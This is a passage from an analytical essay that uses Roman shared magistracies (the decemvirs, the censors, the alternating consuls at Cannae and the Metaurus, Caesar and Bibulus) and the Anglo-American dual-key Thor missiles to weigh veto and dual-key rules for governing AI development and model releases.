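The traditional dictatorship lapsed at the end of the third century BC. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022) stresses that a century or more separates it from the dictatorships of Sulla and Julius Caesar. Sulla's dictatorship had no fixed end, and Caesar eventually became dictator for life. According to Burden-Strevens, the later historian Cassius Dio thought that the Republic could survive only while it could resort to temporary, limited one-man rule, and that the public's loss of confidence in the dictatorship helped to destroy the Republic.

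Rome began 52 BC without consuls because violence had prevented the elections. After the politician Publius Clodius died in a fight between rival gangs, his supporters burned down the Senate house. The Senate then arranged for Pompey, the leading general in Italy, to become sole consul. The online article *Roman Dictator* gives two explanations, which could both be true: the senators wanted to deny him a dictatorship, and they wanted to end the deadlock. The tribunes could still veto Pompey, and his office would expire at the end of the year, but he had no fellow consul who could block his actions.

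Later that year Pompey took a colleague, Metellus Scipio, whose daughter he had recently married. This formally restored the second consul, but a keyholder who owes his place to the other keyholder and belongs to his family is unlikely to make the separate investigation that prediction 1 calls for.

### Two boards of ten

In 452 BC the consul Publius Sestius proposed that ten men, the decemvirs, should replace the next year's consuls and write down Rome's laws. His colleague could have vetoed the proposal but did not. Webb compares the surviving versions. In Livy's, Sestius acted against his colleague's wishes, while in that of Dionysius of Halicarnassus, the colleague was too ill for public business. If Dionysius is right, the change of government went through because a consul was ill, as prediction 5 would lead us to expect under a veto rule. The two men already elected consuls for 451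 BC gave up the office, and both received seats on the board.

While the decemvirs governed, Rome had no consuls or tribunes, and citizens had no right of appeal. In the first year one decemvir led at a time. He had twelve lictors with fasces and called the Senate together, while each of his colleagues had a single attendant. Dionysius says each man led for an equal number of days, agreed in advance. According to Zonaras, a Byzantine writer who preserved parts of Dio's history, the lead changed daily. Any of the other nine could veto the leader's decisions.

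Cicero, Livy and Dionysius all praise this board. Livy also warns that unanimity among rulers can harm private citizens, although he thought these ten treated everyone fairly. His warning is close to prediction 4, that keyholders who get on well may serve each other at the expense of outsiders.

Appius Claudius is said to have been the only member of the first board to serve on the second, in 450 BC, and he quickly won over his new colleagues. The ten agreed not to veto one another's decisions, and Dionysius says that whatever one of them approved, all would ratify. Each now had twelve lictors with axes, so 120 lictors crowded the Forum. They also decided to hold office for life, and Livy and Dionysius both compare them to ten kings. Their rule ended only after the army and much of the population turned against them.

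The agreement let each decemvir act unopposed in return for not opposing the others, an extreme case of the vote-trading in prediction 4. It also made the board what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, in which any member can approve a measure for the whole group. Such a board can be much more dangerous than a lone ruler, because one member's mistake is enough to pass a bad proposal. If each of ten members independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a bad proposal for a good one, the chance that at least one of them will approve it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, compared with 10% for a lone ruler with the same judgement.

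Webb concludes that the first board owed its success more to each member's right to overturn a colleague's decision than to their equal power. The story fits that conclusion but cannot prove it, because the second board gave up the rotation and the time limit along with that right. Neither board had other magistrates beside it, so their absence does not explain why the boards behaved differently, though it helps explain why the second was so hard to remove, in line with prediction 6.

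There are also good reasons to doubt the story. It comes from the same late writers as the story of the first consuls. They disagree about how the first board took turns, and the contrast between ten wise lawgivers and ten tyrants is suspiciously neat. Livy said he wanted to give readers good and bad examples. The legal historian Anna Tarwacka therefore reads his account of a much later crisis partly as a moral lesson, and his account of 450 BC calls for even more caution. The story is better evidence that educated Romans in the first century BC thought sharing power worked when colleagues took turns and could stop each other, and failed when they promised not to stop each other.

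### How the censors worked

The evidence for the censors is stronger, because their rule changed during Cicero's lifetime. Voters chose two censors about every five years, for a term of eighteen months. The censors counted the citizens, drew up the list of senators and could punish misconduct with a mark of disgrace, which might cost a senator his seat. *Colleagues with rules* (Tarwacka, 2024) explains that a censor had to give a reason for a mark but did not have to prove anything. The mark stood unless his colleague objected.

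This was a veto rule. Mommsen and De Martino thought instead that the censors had to decide together, but a remark of Cicero's counts against this view. He says that Tiberius Gracchus, censor in 169 BC, won a second consulship because he had hidden nothing from his colleague. Tarwacka infers that a censor had no duty to tell his colleague what he was doing. If so, a censor who might object had to find out for himself what his colleague was doing, which is the weakness of the veto rule described in prediction 5.

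The veto sometimes protected people. In 142 BC the censor Scipio Aemilianus wanted to punish a man named Asellus, but his colleague Mummius blocked him. The veto could also bring the office to a halt. In 204 BC the censors Claudius Nero and Livius Salinator, who were old enemies, each tried to disgrace the other, and Salinator then tried to punish 34 of Rome's 35 voting tribes. Each vetoed the other, so none of these penalties took effect. In 65 BC Catulus and Crassus disagreed about granting citizenship to people living north of the river Po, did none of their work and resigned. A veto rule can cause as much paralysis as a dual-key rule when both keyholders are present and determined.

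The Romans once gave part of the censors' job to a single man. After the defeat at Cannae in 216 BC left the Senate short of members, they appointed Fabius Buteo, the oldest living former censor, as dictator to fill the gaps. Livy says Buteo objected that nobody should have a censor's power alone, or have it twice. He therefore limited himself by removing nobody from the existing list and choosing new senators by the offices they had held or their honours in war. He finished the work in public the same day and resigned.

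Webb points out that Buteo left out the judgement of character that censors normally made. His fixed criteria let bystanders check his work without a second keyholder, but the criteria could not exclude a dishonest man with a good war record. Tarwacka warns against taking Livy's account of this crisis literally, so the modest old man he describes may be partly an invention.

### The law of Clodius

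In 58 BC the tribune Clodius carried a law restricting the censors. According to Asconius, a first-century AD commentator on Cicero's speeches, it forbade them to leave a man out of the Senate or disgrace him unless someone had accused him before them and both censors had condemned him. Previously the censors had removed senators by leaving their names out when they read the list aloud, and they had removed 64 this way in 70 BC. Under the new law the accused could answer the charge, and he was safe if either censor did not condemn him.

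Cicero called the censorship the teacher of decency and moderation, and complained that Clodius had abolished it. Mommsen thought Clodius's law only wrote down existing custom. Jeffrey Tatum argued in 1990 that it was a real change, because one censor's mark had previously stood unless the other actively opposed it, and because senators had no traditional right to defend themselves. He also cited how strongly Cicero opposed the law and how soon it was repealed. Webb finds Tatum convincing.

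Cicero's anger is the weakest part of this case. Clodius had driven him into exile in the same year, and Cicero would probably have attacked any law Clodius proposed. The repeal is better evidence, since repealing a law that changed nothing would have had little point.

The law also fits prediction 2, that each side will try to control what happens if the keyholders disagree. Clodius left both censors in place but changed the default from expulsion to keeping one's seat, which benefited every senator whose misconduct could have led to expulsion. A law that required two regulators to agree before withdrawing an AI model from the market would protect the model's developer in the same way.

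Scipio, Pompey's new colleague, had the law repealed in 52 BC. Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 40.57) thought the repeal ended up harming the censors, though it had looked like a favour to them. While the law was in force, nobody blamed them for the unworthy men who remained. Once they could again expel people on their own authority, they had to choose between making enemies and taking the blame for leaving such men in place, and Dio says that sensible men no longer wanted the job.

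This supports the claim in prediction 5 that a dual-key rule lets reviewers avoid an open refusal. But only one pair of censors served under the law, and the law introduced a hearing as well as a second key, so some men may have kept their seats because accusers were unwilling to come forward.

### Piso says nothing

The next censors, in 50 BC, were Appius Claudius Pulcher and Calpurnius Piso. Claudius expelled many senators, including the future historian Sallust, and many members of the equestrian order, the rank below the Senate. Dio reports that Piso disagreed but did not object, because he wanted no quarrel and no responsibility. The expulsions stood.

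One translation has Claudius "overruling his colleague", which would mean that he ignored a veto. Webb rejects this translation because Dio says that Piso did not try to obstruct Claudius. Webb prefers to say that Claudius forced his colleague's hand. Dirk Kukofka took the episode as proof that the veto rule had returned and that each censor again had the full power of the office, subject to his colleague's tacit approval.

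Two years earlier, the same silence would have saved the senators' seats. Rome offers no closer comparison of the two defaults, because the office and most of the Senate's members were the same. The case also reveals a gap in prediction 5, according to which the veto rule fails because objectors are absent or hear too late. Piso was in office and knew what Claudius was doing, but was unwilling to face him. Also according to the prediction, people use silence to avoid an open refusal only under a dual-key rule, but Piso did so under a veto rule.

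Clodius's law, unlike earlier notice, would have helped the senators whom Claudius expelled, because Piso would have had to condemn each of them himself. A dual-key rule for AI would similarly require a timid reviewer to approve a risky training run openly before it could start.

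## Alternating command against Hannibal

War tested shared power more severely than the censorship did, because new censors could readmit a senator whom their predecessors had wrongly expelled, but a lost battle could not be undone. After the Carthaginian general Hannibal invaded Italy in 218 BC, three pairs of Roman commanders who disagreed about tactics or disliked each other had to share command, and each pair did it differently. The main accounts are by Polybius and by Livy, who wrote *Livy's History of Rome* more than a century later.

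### Fabius divides the army

Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene in 217 BC, and the Romans made Quintus Fabius Maximus dictator. Fabius avoided a pitched battle and followed Hannibal at a distance, expecting an invader who lived on plunder to grow weaker. His master of the horse, Marcus Minucius, wanted to fight. While Fabius was away in Rome, Minucius attacked Hannibal's foragers near the town of Gerunium, and exaggerated news of a victory reached the city. The people then voted to give Minucius the same power as the dictator. According to Livy, only Gaius Terentius Varro, who would be consul at Cannae a year later, dared to speak for the proposal.

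Mommsen, whose history Elpenor reproduces online, called this division of a dictator's power "unconstitutional and absurd". He cites an inscription on a gift that Minucius, as dictator, dedicated to Hercules.

Fabius and Minucius could either take turns commanding the whole army or each command half of it. Polybius says Fabius offered both arrangements and Minucius chose to divide the army. In Livy's version, Minucius asked to alternate command daily or for longer periods, and Fabius refused. In Plutarch's *Fabius Maximus*, Fabius also refuses, because he thinks it better to command part of the army alone than all of it in turns.

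Whoever chose to divide the army instead of alternating command, the reasoning is sound. If the two had alternated, Minucius could have risked every soldier on his first day, before Fabius could take over. With the army divided, he could lose only his own half.

Hannibal nearly destroyed Minucius's troops. He knew about the quarrel between Minucius and Fabius, so he hid about 5,500 men in the hollows around a bare hill and sent a small force to occupy the top. Minucius attacked the hill with his light infantry, then his cavalry and finally his legions, and the hidden men struck from all sides. Fabius brought up his own troops in good order, the survivors rallied behind them, and Hannibal withdrew. Minucius then put himself back under Fabius's command.

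Fabius could rescue Minucius because he had an army that Minucius had no power to commit to battle. But dividing the army also made the trap easier to set, since Hannibal had to surround only half of it. The story flatters Fabius, and one of the earliest Roman historians of the war, Fabius Pictor, belonged to his clan.

### Six days at Cannae

The consuls of 216 BC were Varro and Lucius Aemilius Paullus. According to Polybius, the Senate had raised eight legions, twice the usual number, which with the allies made an army of about 80,000 infantry and 6,000 cavalry. The Senate had also already decided to fight, so the consuls disagreed only about when and where. Hannibal had the stronger cavalry, so Paullus wanted to lure him away from the flat country to ground where infantry would decide the battle. The only reason Polybius gives for Varro's opposition is inexperience.

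Polybius does not number the days or name the commander on each, but since the consuls were taking daily turns as usual, his account gives this sequence:

| Day | In command | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probably Paullus | The Romans camp about nine kilometres from Hannibal, and the consuls quarrel |
| 2 | Varro | He advances despite Paullus's protests; Hannibal attacks the marching column, but the Romans have the better of the fight |
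| 3 | Paullus | He does not want to fight but can no longer withdraw safely, so he camps by the river Aufidus |
| 4 | Probably Varro | Hannibal's men prepare for battle |
| 5 | Paullus | Hannibal offers battle and Paullus declines; Hannibal's horsemen harass Romans fetching water |
| 6 | Varro | He leads the army out just after sunrise |

Varro's march on the second day mattered almost as much as the battle. Paullus had full command the next morning, but he could no longer lead the army elsewhere as he had wanted. The march fits prediction 2, that a party will try to change the default before the other can respond. The battle came when command changed hands, as prediction 3 would suggest.

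Livy instead writes that a council of war decided to follow Hannibal to Cannae, and that only Servilius, a consul of the previous year, supported Paullus in opposing this. If he is right, the army reached the plain because of a majority vote, not because it was Varro's turn to command.

Livy also describes an earlier occasion when Paullus did stop Varro. Hannibal had left his camp looking deserted, with silver lying about as bait, and Varro gave the signal to advance. Paullus sent word that the sacred chickens had given a bad omen. Varro was annoyed but afraid to ignore it. Two escaped slaves then revealed that Hannibal's whole army was waiting behind the nearest hills.

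On the morning of the battle, Varro raised the signal for battle without consulting Paullus. Livy says Paullus disapproved but followed because he was bound to support his colleague. By then Varro's troops were already crossing the river, and if Paullus had refused, they would have had to fight without him. Neither historian mentions an omen or a formal veto that day.

Hannibal's centre gave ground, drawing the Roman infantry forward until his African troops could attack it from both sides and his cavalry from behind. Paullus died, and Varro escaped with a few dozen horsemen. Polybius says about 70,000 Roman and allied infantry died and only about 370 of the 6,000 cavalry got away. Livy says 45,500 infantry and 2,700 cavalry were killed. Polybius's figures for infantry killed, captured and escaped add up to about 83,000, which is more than he says the army had, so Livy's total is easier to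 believe. Hannibal lost about 5,700 men according to Polybius and 8,000 according to Livy.

### Did taking turns lose the battle?

Polybius had a personal reason to protect Paullus's reputation, because his patron, Scipio Aemilianus, was Paullus's grandson. Sánchez Vendramini (2014), in *A morte de Aemilius Paullus em Cana*, argues that Polybius turned a defeated general into a hero. In Polybius's account, Paullus survives unhurt while the cavalry around him are slaughtered, then rides to the centre to die with the infantry. Sánchez Vendramini finds this hard to believe, because Paullus was a consul in a purple cloak and every enemy soldier wanted to kill him. Livy instead has a slinger wound Paullus early on, and the later historian Appian has him fighting in the centre with a thousand horsemen. These differences suggest that none of the three historians had good information.

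Ancient writers all blame Varro, but Sánchez Vendramini sides with the modern scholars who reject this tradition. He points out that the Senate kept Varro in command of a region of Italy from 215 to 213 BC and gave him another command in 208. Varro was therefore not in disgrace, but this doesn't establish who ordered the attack. Livy, who thought Varro mainly responsible, says that the Senate publicly thanked him on his return because he "had not despaired of the republic".

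Yozan Mosig, a psychology professor with a long-standing interest in the Punic Wars, goes further in The History Herald's *New Perspectives on the Battle of Cannae*, arguing that Paullus was in command on the day. His evidence is that Paullus refused a horse on which he could have escaped and that the Romans later trusted Varro with an army. If he were right, the more cautious consul would have chosen to fight on his own turn, and alternating command would not explain why the Romans fought. But Paullus could have refused to flee without having ordered the battle, and the story of the horse comes from Livy, whose account of Paullus's death is no more reliable than the others.

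Even if Varro did give the order, the effect of taking turns depends on what it is compared with. As sole commander, Varro would probably have fought at least as soon, while Paullus would have waited, perhaps for better ground. Under a dual-key rule, the Romans would have stayed in camp until both consuls agreed to fight, while Hannibal's horsemen kept attacking the men who fetched water. Delay could still have helped the Romans, because Hannibal was short of food. Livy says Hannibal had hardly ten days' grain shortly before the march to Cannae.

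Two other cases from 217 BC count against blaming the system alone. The consul Flaminius lost his army at Trasimene with no colleague there to share the command. Later that year the consuls Servilius and Atilius took over from Fabius and Minucius and, in Livy's words, acted "in the most perfect harmony", both following Fabius's plan. Alternation explains at most when and where the Romans fought at Cannae. The scale of the defeat owed much more to Hannibal's tactics.

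### Two enemies at the Metaurus

In *Book 27* of his history, Livy tells a happier story about two consuls who disliked each other. Senators wanted Gaius Claudius Nero as a consul for 207 BC but thought him impulsive, so they looked for a prudent colleague to restrain him. They chose Marcus Livius, a former consul who had lived in the country for years after the people convicted him. Livius saw no need to reconcile with Nero, because he thought each man would be more alert if he knew that his failure would benefit his enemy. The Senate made them reconcile anyway.

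Nero was to face Hannibal in the south while Livius faced Hannibal's brother Hasdrubal, who was bringing a second army over the Alps. The consuls were at opposite ends of Italy, so they did not need to alternate command. Then the Romans captured a letter from Hasdrubal proposing to meet Hannibal in Umbria, in central Italy. The rules confined a consul to his own region, but Nero took 7,000 picked men and marched north to join Livius. He told the Senate his plan but did not wait for permission.

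Nero was more careful with his colleague. He sent messengers ahead to ask whether he should come openly or secretly and whether the armies should share a camp. Livius's men took Nero's soldiers into their own tents at night so that the camp would look no bigger. This nearly fooled Hasdrubal, but his scouts reported that the bugle had sounded twice in the consul's camp, a sign that both consuls were there.

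At a joint council of war, many officers wanted to let Nero's tired men rest. Nero persuaded the council to fight at once, before Hannibal noticed that he was gone. Livius still had the formal lead, because they were in his region and *Book 28* says it was his turn to take the auspices that day. At the river Metaurus, a hill blocked Nero's wing, so he led some of his men behind the Roman line to the other end and attacked Hasdrubal's flank and rear, which decided the battle.

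Hasdrubal died and his army collapsed. Livy reports 56,000 enemy dead and about 8,000 on the Roman side, whereas Polybius gives about 10,000 and 2,000. Livy may have chosen his figure for the enemy dead partly to match the Roman losses at Cannae, since he describes the victory as repayment for that defeat.

The consuls agreed to share one triumph. Livius rode in the chariot at the head of his soldiers because the battle had taken place in his region, under his auspices, and his army had come home. Nero's army had to stay in the south facing Hannibal, so he rode alone on horseback. The soldiers sang more about Nero than about Livius, and spectators said the real triumph was Nero's. Each man received a kind of credit the other lacked, which may have made agreement easier.

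Their friendship did not last, and as censors three years later each tried to disgrace the other. They had equal powers and a veto in both offices, so the rules alone cannot explain why they cooperated as consuls in 207 BC. A common danger and pressure from the Senate probably mattered more.

Nero's march also shows that the bolder party is not always wrong. He left a weakened camp close to Hannibal, and if Hannibal had attacked it, historians might have treated Nero as they treated Varro. Livy writes that people in Rome waited for the result before praising or condemning Nero, which Livy thought a very unfair way to judge him.

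### What the next turn cannot undo

When an action is irreversible, taking turns protects a cautious party much less than a veto does, because the other party needs only one turn to act. Suppose that on each day in command a bold general has a 10% chance of starting a battle he should have avoided, and his cautious colleague never makes that mistake. Over 20 days of sole command, the bold general would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of starting such a battle. If the two alternate, he commands for ten days, and the chance is still 65%.

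If a decision is reversible, the cautious party can cancel a mistake when its turn comes, so the mistake lasts at most one turn. In the earlier model of a developer and a reviewer, a change was hard to reverse only because both keyholders had to agree to reverse it, but the loss of an army is irreversible under any rule.

The clearest AI equivalent is the open release of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run it. If one keyholder publishes them during its turn, the other can remove the download page the next day but cannot recall the copies. The keyholders can still publish the weights later if they keep them private for now.

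A company that lets customers use a model only through its own servers can withdraw access, so alternating control of that access is much less dangerous. But even after losing access, users keep any harmful instructions they have obtained, and they can train an imitation of the model if they have collected enough of its answers. Inside a company, managers can likewise switch off a model but may not be able to trace every change it made to other systems. Starting a training run is mostly reversible, apart from the money spent, as long as the developer can stop the run and nobody has copied the model.

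A cautious party can also misuse its turn. If it deletes the only copy of a model, the other party can restore the model only by retraining it at great expense.

The keyholders could take turns making reversible decisions, with both required to consent to irreversible ones. Some steps would be hard to classify, such as Varro's march on the second day, in which few soldiers died but which left Paullus with no safe way back. A company could create a similar problem by giving hospitals access to a model they soon came to depend on. The other keyholder could still withdraw the model, but might no longer be able to do so safely.

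## Caesar and Bibulus: a veto that was ignored

The consuls of 59 BC were Gaius Julius Caesar and Marcus Calpurnius Bibulus. Caesar passed a series of laws over Bibulus's opposition. Bibulus was in Rome, knew what Caesar was proposing, and publicly refused his consent before the vote. The case therefore tests prediction 6, that a determined party will ignore a veto unless someone else can force that party to stop.

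### A colleague chosen to say no

Caesar's opponents had funded bribes to elect Bibulus, so that Caesar would have a colleague who could veto him. According to Suetonius's *The Life of Julius Caesar*, Caesar campaigned with Lucius Lucceius, who promised voters bribes in both their names. Leading senators feared what Caesar might do with a colleague who agreed with him, so they let Bibulus promise the same amount, and many of them contributed. Even Cato, Bibulus's strict father-in-law, did not deny that this bribery was good for the state.

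The Senate also assigned the new consuls unimportant duties for after their year in office, "mere woods and pastures" instead of a province with an army. Insulted, Caesar turned to Pompey, who was angry that the Senate had been slow to approve his settlement of the East. Caesar reconciled Pompey with the very rich Marcus Crassus, and the three agreed that nothing should happen in public affairs that any one of them disliked. Historians call this pact the First Triumvirate. It gave each man a private veto, which had no legal force, but the others had reason to respect it because they needed his support.

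### The land bill

Caesar proposed giving public land to citizens. Cassius Dio writes in his *Roman History* that nobody could find fault with the bill, and that Caesar pretended he would not introduce it against the leading senators' wishes. Cato held up the debate in the Senate with long speeches, so Caesar took the bill directly to the people.

Dio writes that Caesar then asked Bibulus at a public meeting whether he disapproved of anything in the law. Bibulus answered only that he would allow no innovations during his year as consul. Caesar begged him to relent, persuaded the crowd to join in and told them, "You shall have the law, if only he wishes it." Bibulus shouted that they would not have it that year, "not even if you all wish it", and left.

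Caesar spoke as if the consuls worked under a dual-key rule, although he did not need his colleague's consent. This put the blame for the delay on Bibulus in front of the people who wanted the land. Caesar then called on Pompey and Crassus, who held no office, to speak for the bill. Dio thinks he did this partly to frighten anyone else who might object.

Three tribunes helped Bibulus obstruct the vote. Dio says that when they ran out of other ways to delay it, Bibulus declared a "sacred period" for the rest of the year, during which the people could not lawfully meet. Caesar set a date for the vote anyway, and his supporters occupied the Forum overnight. They let Bibulus through to the temple of Castor, where Caesar was speaking, partly out of respect and partly because they did not expect him to go through with his opposition. When he tried to speak, they threw him down the steps.

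Plutarch, in his *Life of Pompey*, gives another version, and the three writers also disagree about what Bibulus did afterwards:

| | Suetonius | Dio | Plutarch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why Bibulus came to the Forum | To announce bad omens | To speak against the bill | Not stated |
| What happened to him | Caesar drove him out by force of arms | The crowd threw him down the steps and broke his fasces | The crowd broke his fasces, and someone emptied a basket of dung over his head |
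| What he issued from home | Announcements of bad omens | Notices that it was a sacred period | Edicts attacking Caesar and Pompey |

None of these sources records that Bibulus managed to say "I forbid", the formal words of a veto. He may have come to say them, but a crowd can easily block a veto that must be spoken in person.

The next day Bibulus complained to the Senate, which did nothing. Suetonius says nobody dared to express an opinion, although the Senate had often passed decrees about lesser disturbances. Dio says the public's enthusiasm for the law had overcome the senators. Plutarch's account is more consistent with fear, since he says Pompey filled the city with soldiers. In his *Life of Cato the Younger*, Plutarch adds that the law made every senator swear to uphold it, with heavy penalties for refusing. Even Cato swore, after Cicero argued that Cato would be no use to Rome in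 exile. Nobody was under a similar obligation to defend Bibulus's veto.

### Eight months at home

Suetonius and Dio both say that Bibulus shut himself in his house after this defeat. Vaahtera (2022), in *Bibulus and the Hieromenia of 59 BC*, thinks he held out longer. Plutarch says he stayed at home for the last eight months of his year as consul, which points to about May, when Caesar was passing a second land law, which distributed land in Campania. A letter Cicero wrote in April also suggests that Bibulus had gone to the Forum in March to oppose other laws. If so, he gave up only after Caesar's supporters had repeatedly used violence against him.

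Historians date the vote on the first land law anywhere from 29 January to 4 April. Caesar had come first in the election, so he should have held the fasces in January and Bibulus in April. If the later date is right, Caesar may have broken the monthly rotation as well as ignoring the veto, unless he had only just invented the rotation, as Simpson believed. Neither Dio nor Suetonius records any complaint about a breach of the rotation.

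Suetonius writes that once Bibulus was at home, Caesar governed alone, and people joked that the year's consuls were "Julius and Caesar". But Cicero's *Letters to Atticus* show that Bibulus became very popular. So many people stopped to read his edicts that it was hard to get past the place where he posted them, and Pompey was miserable about what Bibulus wrote about him.

One of Bibulus's refusals did hold, when he postponed the elections, which usually took place in July, until 18 October. In July Caesar made a long speech urging a crowd to march on Bibulus's house, but Cicero says nobody responded. The tribune Vatinius tried to imprison Bibulus, but according to Dio the other tribunes stopped him. In these cases people Caesar needed refused to help, whereas the crowd had been on his side in the vote on the land law. The postponement achieved little, since the voters still elected Caesar's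 father-in-law and a close ally of Pompey as the next consuls.

### Watching the sky

Bibulus also had a religious means of blocking an assembly. A Roman magistrate could watch the sky for signs from Jupiter, such as lightning, and if he announced that he had seen one, an assembly could not lawfully meet that day. Scholars disagree about whether he could do this from home.

Vaahtera argues that Bibulus could not announce omens by edict. An augur, a priest who specialised in such signs, had to consecrate the place where the observer stood. The observer also had to announce the sign in person before the assembly began, and the sign applied to only one day. Vaahtera therefore doubts Suetonius's story about omens by edict, and points out that Cicero mentions the edicts in his letters but never says that they announced omens. Vaahtera does accept that Bibulus had properly watched the sky earlier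 in the year.

Lindsay Driediger-Murphy, in *Roman Republican Augury* (2019), argues that watching the sky was enough on its own, because the magistrate had asked Jupiter a question and was waiting for an answer. A review of her book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* objects that the tribune Milo, two years later, gave notice that he would watch the sky on every assembly day but still had to hurry to the voting ground to make his announcement.

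In *The Leges Clodiae and Obnuntiatio* (1986), Mitchell suggests that if the law had ever required an announcement in person, custom had since relaxed that rule. His best evidence is that contemporaries took Bibulus's objection seriously. In 58 BC Clodius, now a tribune, quarrelled briefly with Caesar and brought Bibulus and the augurs before a public meeting. Bibulus said he had watched the sky, and the augurs said that no one could lawfully do business with the people when someone had done so.

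Even this ruling did not undo the laws. Morstein-Marx (2021), in *Caesar's First Consulship*, concludes that they remained formally valid while Bibulus and some other senators continued to question their legitimacy. Officials had begun to apply them long before the augurs spoke. By July 59 BC Pompey was in Campania as one of the twenty commissioners distributing land.

Many people would also have lost out if the laws were annulled. Suetonius says that 20,000 citizens received land and that the tax-collecting companies had a third of their debt to the state cancelled. Pompey stood to lose his eastern settlement. Clodius himself, a patrician by birth, could be tribune only because Caesar had helped him become a plebeian, and Bibulus told another meeting that bad omens had made that change void too.

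Caesar had therefore changed the default on a large scale, as prediction 2 would suggest. Disagreement would previously have left the land undistributed, but now it left his laws in force, and his opponents needed a majority to repeal them.

### Did Bibulus abuse his veto?

Morstein-Marx thinks historians have too readily accepted that Bibulus and Cato were in the right. In his view, they stretched obstruction far beyond its customary limits, so they were not defending an established constitution. Bibulus gave no reason for rejecting the land bill, offered no amendment, and then tried to close the assemblies for the rest of the year by declaring holidays. Earlier and later consuls also used holidays to prevent votes. Sulla and his colleague did so in 88 BC, but Vaahtera notes that they acted together, whereas Bibulus claimed the power for himself against a colleague of equal rank.

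Caesar's conduct was new as well. Mitchell finds no documented case before 59 BC of a magistrate using sky-watching in this way to stop an assembly, and thinks that probably nobody had defied a colleague's announcement of it by going ahead. *La actividad consular de Bíbulo ante la transgresión constitucional* (Heredia Chimeno, 2020) describes Roman custom as always changing, so it offered no clear way to settle the matter. Cicero, who disliked what Caesar was doing, wrote in a letter that spring that Cato had made a mistake, but he put more of the blame on the men who had ignored the omens and the laws.

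Cicero's division of the blame seems fair. Refusing one bill without giving a reason was obstinate but within a consul's rights. Banning every assembly for the rest of the year would have given one consul control of all legislation, and it made Caesar's defiance look more reasonable to people who wanted the land. None of this justified assaulting a consul and wounding tribunes. A keyholder who blocks one decision and explains why is more likely to find people willing to enforce the refusal.

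### What had held the veto up

A Roman consul had no police to enforce his veto. In most years he could rely on his colleague's respect for custom and on the Senate, which could condemn a consul who went too far. The colleague also had his career to consider, since after his year in office he would sit in the Senate among the men he had offended and want their support for a command, a triumph or a second consulship.

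These supports had never been very strong against a popular measure, and Mitchell notes that intercession rarely stopped one. But resistance could work. In 60 BC the consul Metellus opposed another land bill that Pompey wanted. A tribune imprisoned him for it, but by June Cicero thought everyone had lost interest in the bill. A year later Pompey had the support of Caesar, who as consul could preside over the vote himself.

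A party that considers only its own interests will ignore a veto if its gain is larger than the loss from punishment multiplied by the chance of being punished. If it would gain 10 units by going ahead and lose 50 if punished, the chance of punishment has to be above 20% to deter it. In 59 BC, Caesar's alliance with Pompey and Crassus made that chance very small. Pompey had soldiers, Crassus had money, and the Senate had already used its best threat by assigning Caesar the woods and pastures as his future province.

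Each success made it less likely that Caesar would be punished. The land law won over the voters, who according to Plutarch were then ready to support anything the three men proposed. Vatinius carried another law that gave Caesar a province and an army in place of the woods and pastures. The Senate added another part of Gaul because, according to Suetonius, it expected the people to give him that too if the Senate refused. Caesar could still be prosecuted later, but that did not help Bibulus during their year in office.

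Seven years after his defeat, Bibulus himself proposed making Pompey sole consul, as Heredia Chimeno notes. By then he apparently preferred one powerful consul to none.

### When the objector has an army

The consuls of 87 BC, Gnaeus Octavius and Lucius Cornelius Cinna, had a similar dispute, but Octavius could enforce his refusal. Rome had recently given citizenship to most of Italy but confined the new citizens to a few voting tribes, where their votes counted for little. Cinna proposed to spread them across all the tribes. Octavius opposed him, and their supporters fought in the Forum. Octavius's armed followers killed many of Cinna's supporters and drove Cinna out of the city. The Senate declared that Cinna was no longer consul and had another man elected in his place.

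The refusal succeeded for a few weeks. Then Cinna went to an army still in the field in Campania, persuaded it that the Senate had robbed him of an office the people had given him, and marched on Rome with the exiled general Gaius Marius. The city surrendered before the end of the year. Their men killed Octavius and displayed his head in the Forum, and Cinna was consul again for the next three years.

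Octavius had the force to enforce his veto, which Bibulus lacked, and the result was much worse. When a keyholder enforces its own veto, the other party has a reason to find more force, and the disagreement turns into a contest of strength. The Senate could not referee in 87 BC because it had sided with Octavius and had no army of its own near the city that could defeat Cinna's.

### Who carries out the refusal?

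An AI keyholder's refusal also needs someone to enforce it if the other side proceeds anyway. Suppose an outside reviewer refuses to approve a large training run and the developer starts it that night. A contract that requires both signatures does not itself stop the computers, so in this case the dual-key rule is no stronger than Bibulus's veto.

A court could order the developer to stop, but the order might come after the run had finished. The data centre's operator could stop the run within minutes if its contract forbade it to run the job without both approvals. But it would have to know about the refusal and be willing to anger what might be its largest customer. If the developer owns the data centre, the decision falls to the developer's own employees, who may be as reluctant to speak up as the senators were in 59 BC.

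Punishment after the event is least reliable when the forbidden action makes the developer stronger. A successful training run could bring in customers, investors and government departments that depend on the new model, just as Caesar's laws gave land to thousands of people who then had a reason to defend those laws. A fine that looked severe beforehand might then be easy to pay or politically difficult to impose. The enforcer must be able to act before the developer makes those gains.

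Giving the reviewer its own switch would solve the problem of delay but could repeat Octavius's mistake. A developer that thought the reviewer was using the switch unfairly would try to move its work to computers beyond the reviewer's reach. It would have less reason to do so if it could appeal quickly to someone neither side controlled. The run would stay stopped during the appeal.

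## Dual keys over weapons: Thor missiles in Britain and air strikes in Bosnia

Caesar could ignore Bibulus's refusal because nothing physically stopped him. Two modern military arrangements came closer to a true dual-key rule. From 1958 to 1963, the British and American governments shared control of the Thor nuclear missiles in England. From 1993 to 1995, NATO aircraft could bomb targets in Bosnia only if both the United Nations and NATO consented. Officers turned physical keys for the Thors, while the "keys" in Bosnia were approvals given on paper or by telephone.

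### Two keys for each missile

Thor was an American missile with a range of about 1,500 miles, so it could reach the Soviet Union from Britain but not from the United States. After 18 months of talks, Britain and the United States signed an agreement on 22 February 1958 that made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments" (Twigge and Scott, 2000, *The Other Other Missiles of October*). The Royal Air Force (RAF) received 60 missiles, each with a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

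Both governments had political reasons for wanting a key. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, American law required the warheads to stay under American control. The British government faced criticism from the Labour opposition, and later from anti-nuclear protesters, over American weapons on British soil.

Launch orders went to each squadron through separate British and American channels. An RAF officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The countdown took 15 minutes.

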